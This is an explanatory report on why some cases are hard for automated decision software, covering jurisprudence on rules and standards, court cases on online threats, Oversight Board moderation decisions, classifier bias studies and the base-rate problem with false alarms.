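# Hard cases in automated decisions: misread context, absurd results, conflicting values and grave stakes

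## What makes a case hard for software?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or a case, or that the software's output settles in practice. A camera catches a speeding car and a computer issues the fine. Social media companies screen new posts with programs that can block them. In some American jurisdictions, judges consult a computed score before setting bail or a prison term. Most automated decisions are uncontroversial, as when a driver caught doing 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone pays the fine. But some go wrong, and others draw objections even when the software has done exactly what its makers intended.

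In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), the American legal scholar Tim Wu gave four reasons why a case might be better left to a person. Software may miss the context or nuance of what someone said. The case may require a choice between conflicting values. Following the rule may lead to an absurd result. The stakes alone may be high enough to merit a human decision. In this report, a case is hard when software cannot settle it well, or should not settle it alone, for one of these reasons. A case is easy when a settled rule clearly covers it and nobody seriously disputes the result.

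The four reasons a case can be hard for software are quite different. Better engineering might almost entirely stop software from misreading context, but it would not make the stakes of a decision any less grave. Knowing how software reaches a decision helps explain why.

### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of decision software follows hand-coded rules. A programmer writes out conditions and their consequences, such as issuing a fine if the measured speed exceeds the limit by more than a set margin. Anyone who can read the code can trace a result back to the line that produced it. YouTube's Content ID, which dates from 2007, works partly like this. As Wu describes it, the program compares each uploaded video with a database of copyrighted works. When it finds a match, it notifies the owner, who can have the video taken down or take a share of the advertising money. The matching is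 sophisticated, but a person set the consequences of a match in advance. Such programs fail in situations the programmer did not foresee. For example, a filter that blocks every post containing the word "kill" will also block many posts about killing weeds.

A classifier is built from labelled examples rather than written conditions. People collect past examples and label each one, say as "threat" or "no threat", and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's output mostly agrees with the labels. *Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) sets out the steps for neural networks, the most common design. Words are first converted into numbers. Google's Word2Vec gave every word in a vocabulary of 700,000 a list of three hundred numbers, so that words used in similar surroundings got similar lists. The network multiplies its inputs by its weights,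 sums the results, and passes them through successive layers to produce a score. During training, a procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the gap between that score and the correct label to find how much each weight contributed to it. It then changes each weight slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over all the examples. Given a new post, the finished classifier returns a score, perhaps 0.83, and the company that runs it chooses the score above which it removes a post.

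Lucy reports that Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues tried this on the European Court of Human Rights, training a simpler classifier on its cases. They fed it 2,000 of the most frequent word groupings, each one to four words long, along with thirty clusters of similar groupings, and claimed to predict the court's decisions with 79% accuracy on average. The score is respectable but is weak evidence that a program can judge, because the words came from the court's published judgments, which judges write once they know the result, and the classifier only found which phrases tend to accompany which outcome.

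A large language model is also a neural network, but it is trained to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. Word2Vec gave "kill" the same list of numbers in every sentence, whereas a language model recomputes the numbers for each word from the words around it, so "kill" gets different numbers beside "forgot the milk again" than beside "life insurance". Further training, much of it on people's ratings of answers, makes the model follow instructions. To decide a case with one, somebody writes the policy and the facts in ordinary language, and the model generates a reply word by word, ending in something like "remove" or "leave up". It will also write out reasons if asked. There are no hand-written conditions to inspect, and the reply can change when the request is reworded. Even the same request can bring different replies, because most systems pick among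 the likely next words partly at random.

### Rules, standards and the edge of a word

Lawyers divide norms into rules and standards, which the three kinds of software handle differently. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before a case arises, as with a speed limit of 50 km/h. The decision-maker settles the content of a standard when applying it, as with "drive with reasonable care". Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they sometimes produce bad results. Standards fit the particular case better, but somebody has to use judgment every time.

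Hand-coded software can apply only rules. A programmer told to code a standard such as "reasonable care" must first replace it with something measurable. A classifier can imitate a standard by learning from cases in which people applied it, but its weights are set before it sees the next case. What people used to settle case by case has then become something close to a rule that nobody wrote or voted on. A language model can take the standard in words and work out what it requires in the case at hand, which is a large part of why older arguments about the limits of software need another look.

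Even a rule leaves some cases open. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with them, but that they also have a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. He later called this the open texture of language. Logic cannot settle whether the word applies in these debatable cases, because no premise supplies the answer. On Hart's view, a decision that an aeroplane is not a vehicle under this rule may be rational and sound without being logically conclusive.

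His essay has a remark that reads today like a comment on machine learning: "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded". Someone has to take responsibility for deciding that the word covers the case. But a classifier needs labels for its training. If the training set contains roller skates, an annotator decided, possibly in a few seconds, whether they were vehicles, and the classifier then applies that decision to every similar case.

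Learning from past decisions brings a further problem, which critics of formalist judges described long before classifiers existed. Formalist judges decide by the text of the rule or precedent and set aside sympathy, purpose and consequences. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of teaching notes, gives an example. Suppose every past case concerned something with four wheels that people normally use on land and that can carry a person. A judge who took those features as the test would keep wheelchairs out of the park and let helicopters land in it. A classifier can go wrong in much the same way when the features that its examples happened to share are not the ones that matter.

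The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller disputed even Hart's core of settled meaning in a reply published the same year. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never by itself determine any legal outcome. If Fuller was right, easy cases are easy because people agree on what the rule is for as well as what its words mean, and software that works from the words alone gets those cases right only by luck.

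Hart thought that in the penumbra the judge has to choose. Ronald Dworkin (1978) denied this in *No Right Answer?* and in earlier essays. He argued that the law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies to a case or does not, while a principle, such as that nobody should profit from their own wrong, has a weight that the judge must balance against opposing considerations. Dworkin's best-known example is a court that refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim. When no rule settles a case, principles still bind the judge. The judge therefore lacks "strong discretion", which Oxford Law Blogs (2024) explains as the position of a decision-maker whom nothing in the relevant body of authority constrains. The judge must find the principles that best justify the law as a whole and work out what they require between the two parties. Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules,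 with the time and ability to do this completely. He held that almost every case has a right answer, which states rights and duties the parties already have.

Part of Dworkin's argument is that some legal concepts are bivalent. A contract is either valid or not valid, and the judge must decide the case accordingly. A natural objection is that at the edge of a vague word, neither "it applies" nor "it does not apply" seems true, and that able judges who know the same law still disagree. Dworkin tried to refute two versions of the claim that a case can lack a right answer, and he did not think disagreement proved that claim, since people also disagree about questions that have answers. Philosophers of law have not settled the matter.

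A footnote in Wu's essay misstates Dworkin's position. It cites his essay "Hard Cases" as stating that when a case falls on the edge of clear rules, judges have discretion to decide it either way. That is the view of legal positivism, Hart's school, and Dworkin describes it in order to attack it. The abstract of his 1978 article confirms that his earlier essays had argued that hard cases have right answers, and that his critics maintained that judges exercise discretion. Some twenty pages after the footnote, Wu's main text correctly describes Dworkin's view that judges fill gaps through moral reasoning about rights.

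If Hart is right, there is no correct answer for a program to find at the edge of a rule, so "accuracy" has no clear meaning there and the remaining question is who should choose. If Dworkin is right, a program could in principle get a hard case right or wrong, but with no answer key, people could check its answer only by going through the moral argument again.

### Wu's argument

Wu asked whether software would displace courts, by which he meant any body, public or private, that hears reasoned argument, resolves a dispute and explains its decision. He concedes that software is fast, costs little per decision and can scale with the size of the problem. It can also prevent wrongs that law can only respond to afterward. For example, the large platforms block known child abuse material before anyone can post it. Wu thinks software has already taken over routine content control.

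In his account, human adjudicators keep two advantages. The first is that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they feel that somebody has listened to them. He thinks this advantage may not last, since people once preferred human travel agents too. The second, more lasting advantage is skill with hard cases, which he defines as disputes where the boundaries of the rules are unclear, where rules contradict each other, or where enforcing them brings in other principles. He variously describes this skill as moral reasoning, sensitivity to changing norms and a practical sense of what works, though he admits that a cynic might call it whim.

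Wu's evidence comes from Facebook and Twitter, software companies that had every incentive to automate but by 2019 had built human institutions for their worst disputes. Facebook had some 15,000 human reviewers and was planning a board of about forty outsiders, sitting in panels of three, to rule on the disputes that remained. The phrase "kill all men" might be hate speech, a joke or a feminist term of art, and removing posts quickly doesn't settle which. Wu concludes that hybrid systems, in which software decides some cases and people decide others, are both likely and desirable. He compares them to an aircraft's autopilot rather than a self-driving car. He thinks courts should automate routine procedure, such as the filing of motions, and considers using software for bail and sentencing "exactly backward".

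The case study supports the prediction better than it supports the claim about skill. It shows that companies under heavy public criticism decided they wanted human adjudicators, but not that those adjudicators decided well, and a company might want them mainly to share the blame. Wu himself doubted that Facebook's board would command much respect. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he also granted that "judgment" can be another word for bias, citing African Americans who are arrested and convicted for minor crimes that white people might get away with.

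Wu's essay covers the four reasons in only a few sentences. Wu treats missed context as a shortcoming of software, groups conflicting values and absurd consequences as cases that are hard "in the jurisprudential sense", and adds high stakes separately. It seems better to separate absurd consequences from conflicting values. When a rule gives an absurd result, nearly everyone agrees that the result is wrong and the difficulty is how to avoid it, whereas people disagree about the result itself when values conflict.

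| Reason | Where the difficulty lies | Would better software remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed context or nuance | In the meaning | Largely, provided the software receives the context |
| Absurd consequences | In the rule | Partly. Software may detect the absurd result, but somebody must authorise it to depart from the rule |
| Conflicting values | In the values | No. Software can produce a choice, but there is no agreed answer to test it against |
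| Stakes that merit a person | In the gravity | No. The objection stands even if the software is more accurate than a person |

### One remark, four difficulties

Wu's example of missed context is the remark "I'm going to kill my husband", which may be a figure of speech or a death threat. The same remark can be used to illustrate all four difficulties.

Suppose a woman posts a phrase that sounds like a threat on a social network, under a photograph of a shed her husband has painted orange. A keyword filter takes the post down. A classifier trained on short texts may do the same, because the phrase was often labelled "threat" in its training data. A language model that also receives the photograph and her friends' replies will very probably recognize the post, correctly, as exasperation. The difficulty was working out what she meant, and better software with more context can do that.

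Now suppose the platform bans any post containing a statement of intent to kill an identifiable person, and a local newspaper quotes the woman's words in its report of a court case. The software correctly classifies the post as a quotation in a news report, but the rule makes no exception for quotations, so the platform removes it. The rule's wording covers a case that its purpose does not, and even a program that understood the post perfectly would still need permission to ignore the wording.

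The police see the original post, and this time there was no orange shed. The couple are separating, she has written angrily about him before, and there is no sign of a plan. Prosecuting her may protect him, but it may also punish a frightened or furious person for words and make other people more careful about what they say in anger, which some would welcome and others would not. Better software might replace a vague worry with an estimate, say a 2% chance of violence, but somebody would still have to decide whether 2% is enough. In the interview with Fitch, Wu says a patient has little reason to prefer a human doctor to a more accurate machine because medicine has a fairly objective measure of success, while in law people cannot so easily agree on what success would be.

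Finally, suppose that the husband is dead, a jury has convicted her of murder, and the post helped prove that she planned it. A judge must set the prison term, which could be life. Nobody disputes what the words meant, the statute fits the facts, and everyone agrees that some punishment is due. Many people would still object to letting a program choose the term. Wu shares this intuition and states it most firmly for the death sentence, even where the machine is more reliable than a jury. This objection does not depend on the software making mistakes, so a lower error rate cannot answer it.

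### What the list leaves out

Many disputes are hard for reasons other than these four. The most common reason is probably missing facts. Whether the woman's post is a threat may depend on something she told her sister by phone, which is not recorded in any database. A person handling the case can call the sister, but software that works only from the material it is given cannot, although engineers can build systems that ask for more. Wu notes in passing that judges often want more facts before they decide, but he does not treat missing facts as a separate kind of hard case.

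Disputed evidence can also make a case hard, even when the meaning of the rule is clear and no values conflict. The woman says that her brother had her phone that evening, and he denies it. Both statements are clear, but they contradict each other. Deciding whom to believe is much of what trial courts do, and it is not obvious that people are good at it either.

A case can also be hard because it is unlike any seen before. Suppose the threat arrives as a recording in the woman's voice, and she says a program made it. A classifier trained on written posts from earlier years may return a confident score without any sound basis. Hart wrote that human invention and natural processes keep producing variants on the familiar, and he saw this as a problem for anyone who applies a rule. Judges face it too, but they can at least notice that a case is new and say so.

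Some of what Wu wrote about the state of the technology has also dated. In 2019 he could describe it as little more than "software intelligent enough to follow rules and replicate existing patterns", with chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as its main successes. A language model can still be described as reproducing patterns in text, since it is trained to do that, but the limit Wu drew from the description no longer holds. Such models apply loosely worded policies to facts that appear in no training example, and they argue either side of a case on request. Interpreting the remark about the husband, his example of what software could not do, is now an ordinary task for them. Wu did warn that it would "risk embarrassment" to say that machines could never make reasoned decisions, and he added that software with a better grasp of nuance might still face the deeper difficulties about rules and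 values.

He also supposed that a program able to pass a Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for human, might soon begin to replicate what we call justice. Programs can now converse fluently, but the argument about justice has changed little, which suggests that fluency and justice were never closely connected.

Wu wrote that software can often explain how it reached a decision but not why. That fit hand-coded rules, where the code itself shows how a decision was reached. Language models come close to reversing this. They can produce a fluent reason for almost any decision, including a wrong one, but even the people who built the network largely don't understand how it reached that decision. The model generates its reasons the same way as the rest of its reply, one word after another, so a woman whose post was removed may receive a clear and courteous explanation that had little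 to do with the removal.

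## Why does software misread jokes, threats and other figurative language?

When people use figurative language, such as irony, hyperbole or metaphor, they mean something other than what they literally say. Listeners usually work out the intended meaning without noticing. In the best-known account of how they do this, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume the speaker is trying to say something sensible and relevant. If the literal meaning would be neither, they look for another meaning that the speaker could have expected them to find. For example, when a colleague says that the photocopier has ruined her life, listeners understand that she is frustrated with it.

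A listener needs more than the words to find that other meaning. "You're dead" means one thing from a friend who has just lost a video game and another from a stranger outside a trial witness's house. The meaning depends on the speaker, the audience, the occasion and what the two sides already know about each other. It also depends on genre, since a threat in a song lyric usually isn't addressed to anyone in particular. Keyword filters, classifiers and language models receive very different amounts of this information.

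| What fixes the meaning | Keyword filter | Classifier scoring one post | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Nothing | Clues in the wording | Profile and past posts, if supplied |
| Audience | Nothing | Almost nothing | The thread and its replies, if supplied |
| Occasion | Nothing | Almost nothing | The date, recent news and attached pictures, if supplied |
| Shared knowledge | Nothing | Associations from its training examples | A great deal of public knowledge, but no private jokes |
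| Genre | Nothing | Clues in the wording | Clues in the wording, plus wide exposure to genres in training |

A language model can use context only if the company supplies it. If the company shows it one post at a time, the model judges each post in isolation, as a sentence classifier would, but at greater expense. Supplying more context costs money, because the price of running a model rises with the length of its input. It also intrudes on users' privacy, because the company may have to search through what somebody wrote to their friends last month to find out whether they were joking. Many users would rather put up with the occasional wrongful removal.

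Software can misread a post because it never received the context or because it drew the wrong conclusion from it. A more capable model helps with wrong conclusions but does little about missing context. A mistaken removal looks the same from outside in both cases, but an engineer can usually tell them apart by rerunning the same system with the full context.

### The Twitter joke trial

People misread jokes too, and in one well-documented case the only software involved was Twitter and its search box. In January 2010 Paul Chambers, a 26-year-old finance supervisor, was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport in Doncaster to Belfast to meet a woman he knew from Twitter. When bad weather threatened the airport, he told her that he had decided to "resort to terrorism", apparently if it closed. About two hours later he heard that it had closed. He then posted a message that some 600 followers could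 read, giving the airport "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!"

According to the High Court's judgment in *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), there was no evidence that any follower found the message even slightly alarming. Five days after Chambers posted it, an airport security manager, off duty at home, found it while searching Twitter for mentions of the airport. He could not tell whether it was a joke and passed it to his own manager, who graded it "non-credible", partly because Chambers had used his own name and was about to fly from the airport. The airport police took no action but referred the matter to South Yorkshire Police, who arrested Chambers at work. An investigating officer later noted that there was no evidence of anything but a foolish joke meant for close friends. After the police consulted the Crown Prosecution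 Service, Chambers was charged with sending a message of a "menacing character". Magistrates convicted him, and the Crown Court upheld the conviction in March 2011.

The High Court quashed Chambers's conviction in July 2012. It reasoned that a message lacks menace if the people who see it, or could reasonably be expected to see it, would brush it aside as a silly joke. The judges noted that Chambers had not sent the message to the airport and was complaining that the airport was closed when he wanted it open. In their view, the language and punctuation did not fit a serious warning, terrorists seldom identify themselves in advance, and he had given many people ample time to report him. The Crown Court had relied on the airport staff's decision to report the message, but the staff were following their duties and had shown no sign of alarm.

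Several of the people who handled the message judged it correctly, but it still went to trial, partly because airport procedure did not let the manager drop the matter. He had to send a credible threat to the Ministry of Defence and a non-credible one to the airport police. The Crown Court had the context but gave it the wrong weight.

A keyword filter would have flagged the message within seconds, but for the wrong reasons. A language model given only the message could have used several of the High Court's reasons, because the grievance, the exclamation marks and the week's notice are all in the text. It would not have had information about the flight booking or the followers' lack of concern. Even the courts lacked some of the context, because nobody produced the woman's side of the conversation.

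### Threats that look like something else

Context can also make a message worse than it looks. After his wife left him in May 2010, Anthony Elonis began posting violent rap lyrics on Facebook under the name "Tone Dougie", with disclaimers that the lyrics were fictitious. He also adapted a comedy sketch about it being illegal to say that one wants to kill the President, replacing the President with his wife and adding the best place from which to fire a mortar at her house. The lyrics, sketch and disclaimers all suggested fiction, but many people who knew him took the posts as threats. His wife, unlike a stranger, could tell whether details such as the cornfield behind her house were real. She obtained a protection order, and his employer fired him.

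Elonis's case suggests that more context may not settle such questions, because the speaker supplies some of it. Anyone can write "this is only a joke." If a platform's software gives weight to disclaimers, people who want to frighten somebody will learn to add them, and if it ignores them, it will remove a good deal of fiction.

The legal question was what state of mind a conviction required. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Elonis if a reasonable person would foresee that others would interpret the posts as a threat. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Elonis v. U.S.* (2015) reversed the conviction because that standard required only negligence, which was not enough under the federal threat statute. A defendant who meant to threaten, or who knew that others would see a threat, would have the required state of mind. The court did not decide whether recklessness would be enough,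 or the constitutional question of free speech.

Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, identified in court as C. W. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. Some messages told her to die. Others were ordinary, such as "Good morning sweetheart", or odd, such as a question about whether he had seen her in a white Jeep. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado's courts convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back. It held that the First Amendment requires the state to prove recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his words as threatening violence, but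 no more culpable state of mind.

A classifier that scored each of Counterman's messages separately would have judged the greeting harmless, and probably the question about the Jeep too. The messages were threatening partly because they accumulated, and each new account split up the message history that a program would have needed to detect this. Missing context therefore causes missed threats as well as false alarms, although complaints about moderation software tend to focus on false alarms.

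Both American decisions distinguish what a message conveys to its recipient from what the sender understood. Software can estimate what a message conveys, but the message is only part of the evidence for what the sender understood at the time. English law makes a similar distinction. In Chambers's case the High Court added that a conviction is unlikely if the sender may have intended a joke, even a poor one in bad taste. A platform can remove a post without settling the sender's state of mind, since removal is not a criminal punishment. But a "threat" label from its software is weak evidence that anyone has committed a crime, and police who receive one still have to do most of the investigation.

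Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate opinion reproduced on FindLaw, wanted speakers to have stronger protection than a recklessness standard provides. One of her reasons was that the line between angry hyperbole and a threat depends on norms that vary greatly between communities, and that jurors from outside a religious or cultural minority are more likely to misinterpret its language. The same worry applies to the people who label training data for classifiers.

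### One mistake, many removals

A jury's misreading affects one defendant, but a platform's software can repeat a misreading across every copy of a post. Two decisions by the Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders set up by Facebook, show how this happens.

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram, which Facebook owns, for a national breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity in photographs removed it. Facebook's rules banned uncovered female nipples but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese on the image. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had taken the case and the campaign month was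 over.

Here the file contained the context, but the software did not use it. The Board recommended better detection of text on images, and newer models that process pictures and text together ought to make this sort of failure less common. The rule itself was sound, unlike in the case of the "napalm girl" photograph, where Facebook's nudity rule covered a famous image of war.

The Oversight Board refused Facebook's request to consider only whether the outcome was right, not whether a person or a program had reached it. The Board accepted that platforms need automation to find prohibited material but objected to relying on automation alone when the technology has a limited grasp of context. It also pointed out that inaccurate enforcement falls mainly on women because the rules treat male and female nipples differently. In a later decision, the Board recalled that it had also asked the company,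 by then called Meta, to keep auditing a representative sample of automated removals. Such audits would catch mistakes that nobody appeals.

Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more posts, including images of mastectomy scars and personal accounts of treatment. Meta removed all fifteen under its nudity policy and reconsidered after the Board raised them. Fifteen posts can't show how often such mistakes happen, and people rather than software may have made some of these. But they show that an exception can fail in practice even after years in the written rules.

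The other decision concerned a satirical cartoon of Colombia's national police crest. A Facebook user in Colombia posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. It showed three officers with raised batons beating a figure on the ground, above a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta's software removed the cartoon sixteen months later. By then it had been viewed three times, and no user had reported it.

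The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the cartoon's removal to a "Media Matching Service bank", a store of images that human reviewers have marked as breaking the rules. Software converts each image into a string of data called a hash and compares other images on the platform with it. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank meant for criminal organizations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, but that safeguard evidently failed here. The software then removed matching copies. It could not detect the mistake because a hash contains no information about the caption, the person posting or the protest in the street.

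Users appealed against 215 of these removals, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. That rate covers only the removals that users appealed, and Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number. It also covers only one image, not the general accuracy of the banks, which Meta did not measure for each policy. Meta later reversed all the remaining removals of the cartoon, so in the five failed appeals reviewers had looked at an acceptable picture and kept it down.

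The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta acted only when the Board asked about the case. In response to the Board's recommendations, Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* described early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find wrongly banked images. Appeals can bring a person back into the process, but they fix the problem only if someone then corrects the source of the error.

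### Dialect, slurs and quotation

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) examined how labellers' mistakes with African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, pass into classifiers. They found that tweets in the dialect were more likely to carry a label such as "offensive" in widely used collections of labelled tweets. Classifiers trained on those collections picked up the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

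In an experiment, labellers marked fewer African American English tweets as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably written in or prompted them to consider the author's likely race. Part of the bias therefore came from labellers lacking context. Giving the finished classifier a user's profile would not necessarily correct this, because it has already learned from the biased labels.

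*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 3,728 short English test cases for hate speech classifiers, divided into 29 groups that each test one ability. Many groups pair hateful sentences with harmless ones that look similar. Some cases contain a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed and use among themselves. Others quote hate speech to condemn it. The researchers ran the cases through two academic classifiers and two commercial products. Perspective, a widely used tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, wrongly flagged most of the reclaimed slurs and most of the quotations. The quotation cases contained all the context needed for the right answer, but the software got them wrong largely because certain words dominated the score.

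Neither study describes the systems that companies can buy today. A language model can follow a written policy that exempts such quotations, so a good current one should do much better than the classifiers of 2021 on a single English sentence of this type.

Moderation systems can disagree sharply about the same sentence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people to seven systems, including general language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different scores, and the gaps were larger for some groups than for others. The study measures disagreement rather than error, but if two systems disagree about a sentence, at least one of them is departing from any single policy a platform might want to enforce. Developers have since replaced several of the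 models. Artificial sentences also have no speaker or audience, so the study cannot show how well a model uses information about either.

Sarcasm is also hard to test for, because the right answer is often unclear. The labels usually come from strangers who read the post without context, and the author may have meant something else. A model that agrees with the labellers 90% of the time might be excellent at predicting strangers' judgments and still misread the author. Human baselines are hard to interpret for the same reason. A friend of the author is a much better reader than a paid labeller, so a comparison with "human performance" means little unless it is clear which of them was tested.

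The gains are also likely to be smaller in languages with little written material online. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) explained that developers train multilingual models on far more English than anything else and rely on patterns carrying over from one language to another. This works tolerably for much ordinary grammar, but less well for slang, insults and local politics, which have no English counterpart. A joke that mixes two languages, or spells a dialect by ear, is harder still. There are also fewer people to write tests in languages with little online text, so a company may not find out how badly its system performs in them.

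The second failure, in which software has the context but misuses it, has probably become much rarer for common figures of speech in English and other well-documented languages. It has declined less for minority dialects and languages with little training text. The first failure has changed only where companies have chosen to supply more context, because no model can infer from a single post that the writer's friends all know he is afraid of flying.

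### Why most alarms are false

Even very accurate software will raise mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose people write 1,000,000 posts containing a violent phrase, and 100 of them are real threats. A detector that catches 99% of the real threats and wrongly flags only 1% of the other posts will flag 99 real threats and 9,999 posts that aren't threats.

It catches 99 of the 100 threats. The remaining 999,900 posts are harmless, and 1% of them is 9,999. The detector therefore raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. As a formula,

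share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. Someone who hears that the detector is "99% accurate" may suppose that a flagged post is almost certainly a threat. In fact it is almost certainly not one. The error is to confuse the chance that a threat sets off an alarm, which is 99%, with the chance that an alarm indicates a threat.

Overall accuracy is an equally poor guide. The detector is right about 99% of the million posts, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of them and miss every threat.

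The numbers in this example are invented, but real threats are certainly a small fraction of the violent things people write. Reducing false alarms matters more here than raising the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more threat, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms. Even then, only about 9% of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless post in 10,000.

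The effect of these false alarms depends on what happens after each alarm. If a person spends two minutes on each one, the 10,098 alarms take about 337 hours, which a large company can staff. If the software deletes every flagged post, it silences 9,999 people who did nothing wrong to remove 99 threats, and some people would accept that trade. Sending the police to every address would be much harder to defend. The security manager in Doncaster reasonably said that even a joke could cause major disruption and needed looking into, but he had only one message to deal with, and a platform that adopted his policy would have thousands.

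A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 10,098 alarms, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would pass on about 98 real threats and 100 false ones. Roughly half the remaining alarms would then be real. But two programs trained on similar text tend to misread the same jokes, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. A check that uses new information, such as the earlier conversation or the relationship between the two people, is more likely to catch the first detector's mistakes.

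## What happens when a rule applied to the letter gives an absurd result?

Software can identify the facts correctly, apply a rule as written, and still reach a result that nobody wants. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and an ambulance drives in to collect a jogger who has had a heart attack. The camera at the gate correctly identifies the ambulance, which is a vehicle, and the computer issues a fine. The fault is in the rule, which covers a case that its makers would have excluded if they had thought of it.

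Wu expected "dangerous or absurd results" from any program told simply to follow the rules. He borrowed the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's observation that written rules often differ subtly from the "real rules". Everybody knows that ambulances may enter the park, so a park keeper might work there for years without noticing that the sign makes no exception for them.

### Why every rule covers too much and too little

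Absurd results come mainly from the generalizations behind rules, rather than from careless drafting. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the example of a restaurant owner who bans dogs to prevent disturbances after customers complain about a boisterous one. The ban assumes that dogs are more likely than most visitors to disturb people who are eating. This is true of many dogs but not of a sleeping guide dog, so the rule is over-inclusive, meaning that its wording covers cases that its purpose does not. It is also under-inclusive, because a parrot or a drunk can disturb diners without breaking it.

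The owner could close both gaps by banning disturbances instead of dogs. But that is a standard, so somebody would have to judge every visitor at the door. Telling the doorman to enforce the ban only against dogs that would cause a disturbance doesn't help either, because he would then be applying the rule's purpose, and the word "dogs" would have very little effect on his decisions. On Schauer's account, a rule functions as a rule only if it has some influence on decisions even where it fits its purpose badly. The owner accepts an occasional silly result because the sign is easy to apply and predictable, and perhaps because he doesn't trust the doorman's judgment.

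Fuller's best-known example against Hart has the same structure. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. Fuller specified that the truck was in perfect working order, so it is hard to deny that it is a vehicle. Hart's open texture concerns things like roller skates, where it is unclear whether the word "vehicle" applies. The word applies to the truck, but banning the memorial seems silly. Fuller concluded that nobody can interpret the rule without considering its purpose. Schauer concluded instead that a rule's language can be clear and still lead to a bad result, and that a legal system has to decide separately what to do about that.

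Fuller also imagined a ban on sleeping in railway stations. At three in the morning, a passenger whose train is late has nodded off sitting upright. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Under the rule's wording, only the passenger has committed an offence. A sensor that detected sleep would also pick out the wrong man, and a more accurate one would do so more reliably.

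### How courts escape the wording

Judges faced this problem long before programmers did. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a Kentucky sheriff was charged with obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier on a murder warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply. It cited an old law of Bologna that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets, and agreed with the view that this law did not cover a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in a fit.

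New York's highest court decided the case of the murderer's inheritance that Dworkin wrote about, *Riggs v. Palmer*, in 1889. Francis Palmer's will left most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Elmer, aged sixteen, poisoned him, apparently to stop him from changing the will. New York's statutes set out how people could make and revoke wills, with no exception for murderers. The majority nevertheless held that Elmer could not inherit, because the legislators could not have intended such a result and nobody may profit from his own wrong. Judge John Clinton Gray dissented. He thought the legislature had fixed the conditions for altering a will, and that taking the estate away would add a second punishment to the one the criminal law imposed. The judges disagreed about whether they had the power to change the outcome, though none of them defended what Elmer had done.

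*Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892) went further. An 1885 federal statute made it unlawful to help bring a foreigner into the country under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A New York church had hired a clergyman from England. The Supreme Court accepted that this fell within the letter of the statute but held that it was outside the statute's spirit, because Congress had wanted to stop employers from importing cheap manual labour. The case for an exception was much weaker than it is for an ambulance, because Congress had listed several exceptions, including actors, artists, lecturers and singers, and had left out clergymen. Congress added clergymen in 1891, too late to help this church.

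Under what American lawyers call the absurdity doctrine, a court may depart from a statute's plain wording when following it would produce a result so unreasonable that the legislature cannot have intended it. John Manning, a Harvard law professor, attacked the doctrine in *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003). He argued that statutes are often the product of bargains. An awkward clause may be what one faction demanded in return for its votes, and a judge who adds an exception to it takes away part of what that faction obtained. The judge cannot know whether the bill would have passed with the exception in it. Judges who ask what the legislature "would have wanted" therefore risk amending the statute themselves.

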